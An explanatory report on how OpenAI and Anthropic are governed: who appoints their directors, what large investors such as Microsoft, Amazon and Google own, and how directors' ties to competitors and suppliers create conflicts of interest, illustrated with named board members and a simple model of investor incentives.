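# Competitor ties on AI company boards and investors' influence over governance

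## Boards, investors and who appoints the directors of AI labs

AI labs are companies that develop large, general-purpose AI models. The two best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Training and running these models takes more money and computing power than a young company can supply, so both labs have turned to Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia. These firms buy shares in the labs and also rent them data centres or sell them chips. Several resell the labs' models to their own customers, and most develop AI models that compete with the labs' products. A *platform investor* is a company that owns part of a lab and also supplies it or distributes its models. The lab it finances is its *partner lab*.

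Under these arrangements, a lab's director may have a *competitor tie*, meaning a job, board seat, shareholding, past post or close personal link that connects the director to a rival of the lab or of its investor. An investor may also influence a lab's decisions, including the choice of directors, without having anyone on the board. How much either matters depends on what directors can decide and who can appoint or remove them.

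### What directors do and what they owe

OpenAI and Anthropic both come under the corporate law of Delaware, the state where most large American companies incorporate. Under that law, the board of directors manages the company's business or oversees the people who do. The board hires the chief executive, sets their pay and can fire them. It also approves new share issues, large loans and acquisitions, and must approve a merger or a change to the company's charter before shareholders vote on it. OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, but he returned four days later after employees and investors put pressure on the board.

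Many decisions never reach the board, and at an AI lab these can include whether to release a new model. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough. A safety committee of OpenAI's parent charity can still halt the release. It is less clear who decides at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had found no explicit rule in the company's share prospectus that sends such decisions to the board.

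Directors owe a *fiduciary duty*, a legal duty of care and loyalty to the organisation they serve. The duty of care requires them to gather the important facts reasonably available and weigh them before voting. Delaware courts find a breach of this duty only where directors were grossly negligent. The standard example is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), in which the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, agreed to sell it after a two-hour meeting without having read the merger agreement. Delaware's legislature reacted the next year by letting companies adopt a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. If directors informed themselves and had no personal stake, courts apply the *business judgment rule*, presuming the decision was proper and not substituting their own view.

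No charter clause of that kind can excuse disloyalty. A loyal director acts in good faith for the company and its shareholders, and puts their interests ahead of the director's own and any other company's. In *Guth v. Loft* (1939), the president of Loft, a confectionery company, had bought a stake in Pepsi-Cola for himself and built Pepsi up with Loft's money and staff. The Delaware Supreme Court made him hand his Pepsi shares over to Loft. A director nominated by an investor owes the company the same loyalty as any other director.

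A *board observer* attends board meetings and receives the papers but has no vote. A contract, often one with an investor, usually grants the right to attend and sets the observer's obligations, chiefly to keep the papers confidential. In *Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019), a US appeals court ruled that two observers were not similar enough to directors to be liable for a misleading share prospectus, in part because they could not vote and the shareholders could not vote them out.

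A shareholder owns part of the company and, if its shares carry votes, helps elect directors and approve mergers and charter changes. It may vote in its own interest, because it owes the other shareholders a fiduciary duty only if it controls the company. Owning shares does not give a shareholder the right to attend board meetings, but a shareholder with a proper purpose can ask to inspect some of the company's records.

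### Charities and public benefit corporations

Both labs add to this ordinary pattern by operating as *public benefit corporations*, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. OpenAI also has a charity above it.

A charity has no shareholders. Its directors also owe duties of care and loyalty, but to the charity and its purpose. They may not pay out a surplus to owners, and no owner can sue them for breaching their duties. Enforcement falls mainly to the state's attorney general, which is why the attorneys general of California and Delaware spent about a year reviewing OpenAI's restructuring before it went through in October 2025.

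The board of a public benefit corporation must weigh three things. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document the company filed before selling shares to the public, lists them as the financial interests of its stockholders, the best interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its public purpose, which is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The statute gives directors a lot of discretion. They comply if they are informed and disinterested and reach a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Only shareholders can sue over how the board balances the three, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

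OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the business as a corporation that has to advance its mission, which is somewhat stronger than the balancing the statute requires. The stronger reading is right on questions of safety and security, where Delaware's attorney general required the directors of the business to consider only the mission as a condition of letting the restructuring proceed. On other questions, the directors of both companies have wide discretion over how to trade profit against purpose, which makes the power to choose those directors valuable.

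### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise capital. On 28 October 2025 the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC. The foundation describes itself as a separate charity that runs its own programmes and controls the business.

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group through special voting rights that only it holds. These let it appoint every member of the company's board and replace any of them at any time. A memorandum between the company and California's attorney general also records this power. The voting rights are separate from the Foundation's shareholding, which OpenAI put at 26% of the business, worth about $130 billion, when the restructuring closed. The Foundation also received a warrant, a contractual right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen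 years. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) excerpts the Foundation's tax filing for 2025, which *The New York Times* obtained. At the end of that year the Foundation held $140.2 billion of equity, and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares not counted in the 26%.

Microsoft's stake is about the same size. In October 2025 OpenAI put it at roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, on an "as-converted diluted" basis, which counts securities that can be converted into shares as if they already had been. Excluding OpenAI's then recent funding rounds, it would have been 32.5%. A bubbles.town post on Microsoft's quarterly filing for March 2026 still puts the stake at approximately 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47% at the restructuring. New share issues shrink the percentage of any holder who does not buy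 more, so Microsoft's and the Foundation's stakes may both have fallen a little during 2026, but that would not change who appoints the directors. Microsoft appoints none, although it owned slightly more of the business than the Foundation did in October 2025.

The Foundation has no owners, so its sitting directors choose new ones. They also appoint the business's directors, and mostly appoint themselves. Of the eight Foundation directors at the restructuring, seven sat on both boards. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and attends the business's board as a non-voting observer. Two bankers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Bret Taylor chairs both boards. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher,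 to its board in September 2026, and he is also a non-voting observer on the business's board.

Most of these directors therefore sit on the boards of both a charity and a company with private shareholders. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the 2025 settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but worries that people who sit on both boards will be dazzled by the profits. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether she is right, since neither board has to publish much about its deliberations.

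### Anthropic

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It has five classes of common stock, two of which consist of a single share each, and those two shares determine who sits on the board.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, holds the company's Class T share. The share has no claim on profits and no vote on general matters, but it lets the Trust elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. One of the four seats also needs a further approval, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter partly written by a bot that draws on the final prospectus. The Trust has places for five trustees and had four in October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists them as Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative,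 who is the chair; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Anthropic's founders helped pick the first trustees, but investors have no part in the current process.

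The founders hold the other single share, a Class F share owned through a company whose members are the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. Class A shareholders divide the other 49.9%. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, so their total share of the vote is higher than 50.1%. Issuing new stock cannot dilute the Class F share's 50.1%. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among the public's Class A votes. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. The Trust's share has no expiry date. If the founders' share did lapse, the Class A holders would elect three directors and the Trust would still elect four.

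On paper, the Trust, not the founders, can choose a majority of the board. The Trust's ability to resist the founders is less certain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Employees have their own class of stock, Class E, which carries voting rights only on limited matters. Stokel-Walker reports that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement among several parties, which suggests that overruling the Trust would take some organising.

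The large outside investors are in neither group. Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic and Google holds 13.4%, according to final prospectus figures reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price of $83 a share, these stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. The percentages exclude extra shares that the underwriting banks could buy, which would lower both slightly. Amazon also has notes that it could convert into more stock, subject to a cap. Both stakes consist entirely of Class N, or *non-voting stock*, which has the same claim on profits as Class A but no vote except where the law requires one. Delaware law requires a vote, for instance, when a charter change would alter a class's special rights to its disadvantage. Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when the holder sells them to an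 unaffiliated buyer, so the buyer would gain ordinary voting rights that Amazon and Google lack. The OpenAI Foundation also holds shares called Class N, but these are unrelated.

Microsoft and Nvidia both bought Class N stock in a $26 billion private sale alongside the public offering, as did Google and the chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC.

### One firm in several roles

These firms have ties to the labs beyond owning shares. Anthropic writes in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". They also supply Anthropic with computing power. Microsoft has a similar range of dealings with OpenAI.

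| Investor and lab | Owns | Supplies | Resells | Competes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About 27% | Cloud computing | OpenAI's models, through its Azure cloud | Copilot and its own MAI models |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 14.6%, non-voting | Cloud computing and chips | Claude, through its cloud | Nova models |
| Google and Anthropic | 13.4%, non-voting | Cloud computing and chips | Claude, through its cloud | Gemini models |
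| Microsoft and Anthropic | Non-voting stock from the November 2026 sale | Cloud computing | Claude, through its cloud | Copilot and its own MAI models |

Nvidia fits the pattern less closely. It owns Anthropic stock and its chips run the lab's models, but it has no cloud marketplace as large as those of the other three companies where it could resell Claude.

The trade between these companies is large even for companies of this size. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the three months to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. That was more than Microsoft's revenue from either Xbox or search and advertising in the same quarter.

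## What counts as a conflict of interest from a competitor tie

Someone has a *conflict of interest* when they are bound to act for one party but have another interest or loyalty that could affect their judgment. A director of an AI lab might own shares in Google, have worked at Meta or be married to a Microsoft engineer. How much such a tie matters depends on what the director has to decide and for whom.

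### A duty to judge and an interest that interferes

Under the best-known definition, from the philosopher Michael Davis, a person has a conflict of interest if they have a duty to exercise judgment on someone else's behalf and an interest that tends to interfere with exercising that judgment properly. *Conflict of Interest*, a study in law and governance, applies this definition to company boards as well as to courts and doctors.

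A conflict of interest need not involve misconduct. Davis's *Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"* discusses an engineering professor whom a university vice-president asks to help allocate limited research money. The professor is also applying for some of it. The vice-president suggests that the professor sit out the decision on that application, but Davis thinks this leaves a problem, because the professor still has to judge the competing proposals. The professor may mark them down without noticing, or may "bend over backward to be fair" and mark them too generously. Nobody, including the professor, can tell which, so the professor is a less reliable judge.

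Valsan (2016), in *Fiduciary duties, conflict of interest and proper exercise of judgment*, gives much the same definition for directors, trustees and others who owe a fiduciary duty. Judges and legal scholars usually defend the strict rules on such people as a deterrent, assuming that anyone who manages other people's affairs is tempted to profit from it. Valsan objects that this does not explain why courts apply the rules to people whose honesty nobody doubts. Drawing on cognitive psychology, Valsan argues that outside interests interfere with people's judgment even when they honestly try to set those interests aside, and that no one can adequately measure or correct the effect. This explanation suits AI labs better than the deterrent one, because their boards have so much discretion that outsiders usually have no correct answer to check a director's vote against.

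Valsan also distinguishes a conflict of interest from *conflicting interests*. When Microsoft and OpenAI bargain over the price of cloud computing, their interests conflict, but each side is free to look after its own. Microsoft has no duty to judge on OpenAI's behalf, just as a bank that can demand early repayment of a loan has no duty to decide what is best for the borrower. A conflict of interest arises only when someone who has to decide for OpenAI also has a stake on Microsoft's side.

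That stake need not be money. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Conflict of Interest* limits the term to clashes between duty and self-interest, and calls a clash between duties to two different parties a *conflict of obligation*. Someone on the boards of two rival labs would have a conflict of obligation even if neither lab paid them. Valsan's account covers both kinds of conflict because it includes the interests of other people. The danger to the lab is much the same in either case.

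### Bias, ordinary stakes and apparent conflicts

Bias is a lean in someone's judgment, whatever its cause. A director convinced that labs should publish their models may lean that way in every relevant vote, but without an outside tie this is not a conflict of interest. A director with a large stake in a rival has a conflict even if they vote exactly as an unconnected person would. Establishing a conflict therefore means examining a director's duties and ties. The voting record adds little, particularly when boards publish as little as those of the AI labs do.

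At most companies, a director's shares in the company itself do not create a conflict either. The director gains when the company gains, which is why many companies pay directors partly in shares. But an OpenAI Foundation director who held shares in the business could gain from a decision that made money at the expense of the foundation's charitable purpose. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust avoid this problem by having no financial stake.

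Ethics codes often divide conflicts of interest into actual, potential and apparent ones. The University of British Columbia's *Ethics and Conflict of Interest* describes a conflict between a private interest and an "official duty", a duty that comes with an office. The conflict is actual if that duty calls for a decision now and the private interest bears on it. It is potential if the interest exists and such a decision is foreseeable but has not yet come up. It is apparent if outsiders reasonably suspect an interest that the person does not have, for instance because a director sold shares in a rival without announcing it. Davis points out that more information would dispel an apparent conflict, but that until people have that information, the appearance can do as much harm as real wrongdoing.

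Having a conflict is not in itself unethical. A business ethics encyclopedia's entry *Conflict of Interest* gives the usual advice, which is to avoid conflicts where possible, disclose the rest and withdraw from the decision if possible. Davis would let a professional carry on despite a conflict if it is not too serious and avoiding it would be a heavy burden, but only with the informed consent of the employer or client. It is harder to say who could give that consent at OpenAI. The Foundation has no owners, so a director's colleagues decide whether to tolerate that director's conflict.

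### Which competitor ties are strongest

A director's tie to a competitor can harm a lab in three ways. The director may leak information, either on purpose or by acting elsewhere on what they learned in the boardroom. They may let the tie bias their vote. They may also divert a business opportunity from the lab to themselves or the rival, as the president of Loft did with Pepsi-Cola. The table ranks the ties from what is usually strongest to weakest, by how much the director stands to gain from the tie or owes the rival, and for how long. *Recusal* means staying out of the discussion and the vote on a matter in which one has a conflict.

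| Tie | Main harm feared | Does time cure it? | Does recusal cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The director's own competing product | Diverted opportunity | No, as long as the product is on sale | Partly |
| Current post at a rival | Leaked information | Only after the director leaves the rival | Partly |
| Current shareholding in a rival | Skewed vote | No, but selling the shares does | Mostly, if few decisions affect the rival |
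| Close personal relationship | Leaked information | Not reliably | Poorly |
| Past post at a rival | Skewed vote, from old loyalty | Usually, within a few years | Mostly, and it is seldom needed |

A director's own competing product comes first because the director usually both holds a position at the rival business and owns a large share of it. They gain personally if the product does well, and they have the authority to act on what they hear. Someone who is only an employee or director of a rival may own little of it, but they still owe it loyalty and cannot serve both companies well when one gains what the other loses.

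Shareholdings vary more in how strong a conflict they create. A few Alphabet shares in a pension fund are too small a part of anyone's wealth to affect a vote at Anthropic, while an early investor's stake in a rival lab might be worth more than everything else the person owns. Personal relationships vary most. A friendship with a rival's engineer belongs near the bottom of the table, but living with the rival's founder could create as strong a conflict as working there. Recusal does little in that case, because the couple can still discuss the company at home.

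People who study boards disagree about how much recusal achieves when a director has a current tie to a competitor. Meyer interviewed several of them for *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards* (2023). Douglas Chia of Rutgers Law School said that the director usually discloses the conflict and the other directors decide what to do. Most often, they let the director stay on the board but leave the room when the matter comes up. Nell Minow, a corporate governance veteran, thought this would not work for AI because "AI issues concern every aspect of operations and strategy". Charles Elson of the University of Delaware said more bluntly, "You cannot compete with the company on whose board you sit."

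David Berger, a Silicon Valley lawyer, defended the looser practice. Companies often invite these directors for their deep knowledge of the industry. California also refuses to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors, partly in the belief that the spread of knowledge between companies creates value. Berger thinks a company has to weigh the director's knowledge against the risk and decide whether it trusts the person's character.

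Trust in a director's character is a good answer to the fear of deliberate leaks, but a weaker one to the fear of skewed votes, since Valsan argues that honest people cannot set an outside interest aside by trying. An honest director also cannot forget one company's product plans while advising another. Minow's objection is therefore convincing for a director who runs a direct rival of the lab, but less convincing for one whose company overlaps with the lab in a single market, where the board can often anticipate which decisions will be affected.

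Davis noticed in the professor's case that leaving the room also reminds everyone whose proposal is under discussion, and people tend to favour those they work with or overcorrect. Davis considers this side effect of recusal somewhat less serious than having the person present.

### Whose competitor matters

The labs' investors have their own competitors, which are not always the labs' competitors. GeekWire reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in May 2026 that he had objected to two possible OpenAI directors, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. But an OpenAI director has a duty to OpenAI, so a tie to a Microsoft competitor creates a conflict only if it could affect the director's judgment on OpenAI's behalf.

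Google competes with both OpenAI and its investor Microsoft. A Google executive on OpenAI's board would have a conflict of interest even if Microsoft had never invested, because Google's Gemini competes with ChatGPT. Google's rivalry with Microsoft in cloud computing and office software gives Microsoft a reason to object, but it doesn't add to the director's own conflict.

The tests give different results for some other companies. Nicole Seligman, an OpenAI Foundation director, is a former president of Sony Corporation of America. Sony's PlayStation competes with Microsoft's Xbox, so Microsoft might dislike an OpenAI director holding a current job at Sony. But OpenAI does not make games consoles, so the job would give the director little reason to favour Sony over OpenAI unless the two companies were negotiating a deal.

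Screening board candidates only for ties to an investor's competitors can miss conflicts that come from ties to the investor itself. A Microsoft executive joining OpenAI's board would pass if Microsoft did the screening, but would have a conflict whenever OpenAI negotiated with Microsoft or planned a product to compete with Copilot.

An investor's rival can also matter to the lab as a possible supplier. OpenAI rents computing power from both Amazon and Microsoft. A director who owns many Amazon shares might judge an Amazon contract too favorably, which would cost OpenAI money even if Amazon's AI models were no threat to ChatGPT. If the lab's board papers contain an investor's confidential prices or chip plans, a director who passed them to the investor's rival could also put the lab in breach of contract. The investor then has a legitimate reason to ask for confidentiality, but protecting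 certain papers is a much narrower request than choosing who may sit on the board.

Anthropic's three big cloud investors compete with one another. If each could keep anyone with ties to the other two off the board, Anthropic would have trouble appointing a director with experience at a large cloud company.

### Shivon Zilis

Shivon Zilis sat on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023. She had worked for Tesla, SpaceX and the brain-implant company Neuralink, all run by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in February 2018. She also has four children with Musk. Zilis testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Local News Matters, 2026).

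When Musk left OpenAI, Zilis, then an unpaid adviser there, asked him whether to "stay close and friendly to keep information flowing" or begin to pull away. Musk preferred that she stay close, and she sometimes told him and an aide what was happening at OpenAI. Sam Altman later invited her onto the board. According to California Insider, Zilis testified that she stopped discussing OpenAI work with Musk after that, and answered "Certainly not" when asked whether passing information to him was part of the job. OpenAI's lawyers disputed this, portraying her as an ally who continued to do Musk's bidding from inside the company and helped with plans to recruit its staff.

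The first two children were born in 2021. Zilis and Musk had agreed to keep it confidential that he was the father. Zilis told Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, in July 2022, after learning that a news outlet was about to report it. The board considered the matter and let Zilis stay. For some months before she disclosed it, the other directors could not have given informed consent, because they did not know the most important fact, that Musk was the father.

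How serious the conflict was at that point depends on whether Musk was a competitor. None of his companies sold a rival to OpenAI's products, although he had considered building an AI lab at Tesla and hiring OpenAI employees for it. The conflict was only potential, and the directors had some grounds for tolerating it. It became actual in 2023, when Musk started xAI, a direct competitor. *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reports that Zilis left the board and quotes her messages to a friend, in which she wrote that there was "nothing to be done" when "the father of your babies starts a competitive effort" and will recruit from OpenAI. Recusal would hardly have helped, since Zilis would still have received board papers of interest to xAI and could not have avoided its founder.

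When asked in court about divided loyalties, Zilis professed "an allegiance to the best outcome for AI for humanity". That may be sincere, but the conflict depends on Zilis's situation, not on motive. The one vote discussed at length in court does not suggest a bias towards Musk. In 2023 Zilis voted to approve Microsoft's $10 billion investment, the deal through which, according to Musk, the other founders "stole the charity".

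### Adam D'Angelo and Bret Taylor

Two current OpenAI directors run other AI companies. Adam D'Angelo, on the board since 2018, is chief executive of Quora, which runs a question-and-answer site and the chatbot service Poe. Semafor describes Poe as a one-stop shop for trying AI services from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Quora is therefore both a customer and a competitor of OpenAI, because someone who pays for Poe may not need a ChatGPT subscription.

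This is the strongest kind of tie in the table, but the overlap is narrow because Quora does not try to build models as advanced as OpenAI's. If OpenAI's board discussed what to charge developers, or whether ChatGPT should offer other labs' models, the outcome would affect Quora directly. A discussion of a new model's safety would affect it much less. D'Angelo could also learn of a planned ChatGPT feature in time to add it to Poe first. Leaving the room for the vote would not prevent this if the board papers described the plans.

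In late November 2023, Altman wrote that D'Angelo had always been clear about the potential conflict and did whatever was needed, "recusing himself when appropriate and even offering to leave the Board". Altman had little reason to flatter a director who had just voted to fire him, though the two still had to work together. Altman gave no examples of recusals, so the public cannot check how often D'Angelo recused himself or whether it was enough. D'Angelo was still on the Foundation's board in May 2026.

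Bret Taylor became chair of OpenAI's board in November 2023 while preparing to launch Sierra, which makes AI customer-service agents for businesses and launched in February 2024 with $110 million in funding. In *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he'll recuse himself* (Robison, 2024), Taylor said he saw no inherent conflict, because Sierra was a customer of OpenAI and other labs and was not trying to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most tasks as well as people. He also described his OpenAI role as governance, not day-to-day operations, and promised to recuse himself "whenever there is a potential for overlap". The venture capitalist Reid Hoffman had instead given up his OpenAI board seat in 2023 to avoid the perception of conflicts with other AI start-ups.

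Taylor's distinction between models and business products was reasonable in early 2024 but has weakened since. In October 2025 OpenAI released AgentKit, a set of tools that businesses can use to build their own agents, including customer service agents. OpenAI can therefore now take business from Sierra, and a potential conflict has at least sometimes become an actual one. Taken literally, Taylor's promise covers this, since it applies to any potential overlap. But as OpenAI's range of business products widens, its chair would have to miss more discussions, and strategy and budgets are hard to divide into parts that concern Sierra and parts that do not.

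### Reed Hastings

The case of Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, shows that a past post can be weak evidence of a conflict of interest. Hastings joined Microsoft's board in March 2007 and was its lead independent director when Facebook (2011) announced that he would join Facebook's board too. In October 2012 Microsoft (2012) announced that Hastings would leave the following month, and he said he wanted to serve on fewer boards. He stayed on Facebook's board until May 2019. *Netflix chief Hastings to leave Facebook board* (2019) noted that Facebook was by then prioritizing live streaming and on-demand video, which competed with Netflix. Hastings was running Netflix at the time, so he had a current post at a company that was becoming Facebook's rival.

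Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed Hastings a director in May 2025. Anthropic's announcement presented his past seats on the Facebook and Microsoft boards as valuable experience and did not discuss conflicts or recusal. Both companies compete with Anthropic, but Hastings had left Microsoft's board more than twelve years earlier and Facebook's six years earlier. What he learned there about product plans is no longer useful to Anthropic or its competitors, and he no longer owes either company a director's loyalty. If he still owned a large block of either company's shares, that would be a separate, current tie, however long ago he left its board.

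Hastings has also left Netflix, where Jay Hoag became board chair in June 2026 (Manfredi, 2026, *Netflix's Jay Hoag Takes Over as Board Chairman*). Hastings was still on Anthropic's board in October 2026 (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The case for recusal is weaker for him than for the other three directors discussed here.

### Altman's stakes in OpenAI's suppliers and partners

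A conflict of interest can arise from a stake in a business partner as well as in a competitor. At the trial in May 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the jury a document listing Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) gives their value at the end of 2025. The largest was a $1.7 billion stake in Helion, a nuclear fusion company from which OpenAI has agreed to buy energy. Altman also held $633 million of the payments company Stripe and $258 million of Retro Biosciences, which develops anti-ageing drugs.

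The fear with Helion, which has no use for OpenAI's product plans, is that OpenAI will pay it too much or sign with it when another supplier is better, because Altman would profit. He holds no shares in OpenAI directly, so money that moved from OpenAI to Helion could leave him richer.

Recusal ought to work better for a supply contract than for a competitor tie, because the contract is a single, identifiable decision. The Law Reporters' *Altman Holds Stakes Worth Over $2B in Companies Linked to OpenAI* reports Altman's testimony that he was "recused from it on both sides" when Helion first agreed in 2024 to supply OpenAI. Zilis similarly testified that Altman and Brockman, who also had a stake, disclosed their interests and did not vote on a Helion proposal during her time on the board.

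Yet Altman had asked the board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and he supported the idea. Zilis thought the proposal came "super out of left field" compared with the other deals the board had considered. Someone who brings a deal to the board has influenced the result before the vote, even if they then leave the room. Altman also chaired Helion's board until March 2026, while spending what he called "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI on securing energy and computing power, according to GeekWire. Helion has a separate agreement to sell power to Microsoft from 2028, so Altman's fortune also depends partly on OpenAI's largest outside investor.

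Molo pressed a similar point about Reddit, in which Altman then held shares. Altman led the negotiations for a content partnership between Reddit and OpenAI in May 2024, which Molo called an "obvious conflict". Altman answered that other people had been in the room, that the board was to approve the final terms, and that this was "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". It was not a recusal in the ordinary sense, because he led the negotiations. The board's approval was still a safeguard, though it came late in the process.

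American disclosure rules require a listed company to tell its shareholders about significant transactions with businesses in which its directors have an interest. The company doesn't have to tell them that a director's other company is a competitor, as Berger explained to Meyer. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in 2026, and Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expects the filing to bring closer scrutiny of Altman's investments. Once listed, OpenAI would have to report large purchases from Helion and large sales to Quora or Sierra, but not that Poe competes with ChatGPT.

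## Why a platform investor wants rivals kept out of its partner lab

A platform investor has no duty to decide what is best for its partner lab. When it objects to a board candidate with ties to one of the investor's rivals, it may be protecting the lab, its own business, or both. The lab needs to know which, because a candidate who would cost the investor money might still make a good director.

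### What a director tied to a rival could do

Suppose OpenAI were considering a director close to Amazon. Microsoft's most immediate worry would be that confidential information could reach Amazon. Board papers can include plans for unreleased products, forecasts of how much computing power the lab will need and the terms on which it buys that power. If Amazon learned the product plans, it could launch its own version first. OpenAI would then lose sales, and Microsoft would lose money both as a shareholder and as a reseller of OpenAI's models.

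The supply terms are Microsoft's secrets as much as OpenAI's. If Amazon knew Microsoft's price, it would know how low it had to bid, and Microsoft would lose either the business or part of its profit. OpenAI might gain from the competition, but it could also lose if Amazon had been ready to offer a much lower price and now bid only just below Microsoft's.

Leaks from a boardroom are hard to prove. In 2002 CCBN, an internet company that handled investor communications for other companies, accused its largest investor, Thomson Financial, of using confidential information from CCBN's board meetings to compete with it. Masulis and Nahata (2013), in *Financial Contracting with Strategic Investors*, cite this as a typical example of the danger, though the accusation is only CCBN's side of the dispute.

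*Exposed* (Pahnke, McDonald and colleagues, 2015) adds statistical evidence from 22 years of data on American start-ups that made devices for minimally invasive surgery and the venture capital firms that financed them. Start-ups that shared investors with many of their competitors were significantly less innovative than start-ups that shared none. Pahnke and colleagues propose that investors pass ideas from one start-up to whichever competitor they expect to do best. They observed only investments and new products, so they could not confirm the leaks directly, but the harm also varied with the investor's opportunity and motive to leak, which makes their explanation more plausible. According to a University of Washington summary of the study, investors are more likely to share information with the company in which they have invested more, and to pass lessons from their first investment in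 an industry to later ones.

Microsoft now owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the same concern applies to it. The two patterns conflict here because Microsoft invested in OpenAI first, which would make OpenAI the likelier source of leaked information, but also has far more money at stake in OpenAI, which would make Anthropic the likelier source.

A director tied to Amazon could also argue for moving work to Amazon's cloud or chips, which would reduce Microsoft's revenue. Whether the move helped OpenAI would depend on Amazon's offer. A second supplier gives a buyer more bargaining power and some protection against shortages. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, has written that using several providers made the company more resilient. But a director who favoured Amazon for personal reasons might support a bad contract.

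The board may also vote on whether to give an investor exclusive rights, or on a sale or merger. If the lab ended Microsoft's exclusive rights or merged with Google, Microsoft could lose technology that its own products depend on. The lab's other shareholders would mostly care about the price. Masulis and Nahata point out that a corporate investor may oppose an attractive bid simply because the bidder is its competitor, or may favour an early sale at a low price if that brings a useful product to market sooner. But one director can rarely decide a vote alone, and from 2019 Microsoft had a contractual right to block a merger of OpenAI's for-profit business. Microsoft therefore had more reason to worry about what a director might learn, or how they might steer a discussion, than about their vote.

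Finally, a director could help a rival recruit. Directors often know which researchers matter most, which of them are unhappy and how much unvested stock would keep them from leaving. The lab would bear most of the damage, but the investor's shares would lose some value and it might have worse models to resell, while its rival grew stronger.

### When an objection helps the lab and when it harms it

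A platform investor can lose money when its partner lab changes supplier, even if the change makes the lab more valuable. Let *s* be the share of the lab that the investor owns, *b* the profit it makes from supplying the lab, and *D* the amount by which the change would raise the lab's value. The investor gains *s* × *D* on its shares but loses *b*, so it opposes the change whenever *b* is greater than *s* × *D*.

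An investor might own 20% of the lab and make a profit of $10 billion from supplying it. If a new supplier would raise the lab's value by $6 billion, the investor would lose $10 billion and gain only $1.2 billion, so it would resist a change that is good for the lab. It would welcome the change only if the lab gained more than $50 billion, which is the investor's supply profit, *b*, divided by its stake, *s*. With a 40% stake, the threshold would fall to $25 billion.

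Now suppose a director leaks the lab's product plans to a rival, which costs the lab 6. The investor loses 1.2 through its shares, and more if it resells the lab's products. Both the lab and the investor would be better off without that director.

| Event | Effect on the lab | Effect on the investor |
|---|---|---|
| Change to a better supplier | +6 | −8.8 |
| Leak of product plans to a rival | −6 | −1.2 |
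| Change to a worse supplier | −6 | −11.2 |

The investor loses in every row, so the lab cannot tell from the objection alone whether it should turn the candidate down. If a candidate has a 50% chance of bringing about the better supply deal and a 10% chance of causing the leak, the lab gains 2.4 on average and the investor loses about 4.5. If the two chances are reversed, the lab loses 2.4 on average and the investor loses about 1.5. The investor objects in both cases, but the lab has reason to agree only in the second. The lab needs to ask what harm the investor expects and whether a confidentiality agreement or recusal would prevent it.

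The lab can benefit from such a director even if it never changes supplier. If the lab seriously threatened to leave, the investor could cut its price by 6, which would leave the lab as well off as if it had switched. The investor would keep a supply profit of 4 and gain 1.2 on its shares, a total of 5.2, compared with 1.2 if the lab left. It would rather give the discount than lose the business, but would prefer a board on which nobody pressed for a discount or a switch.

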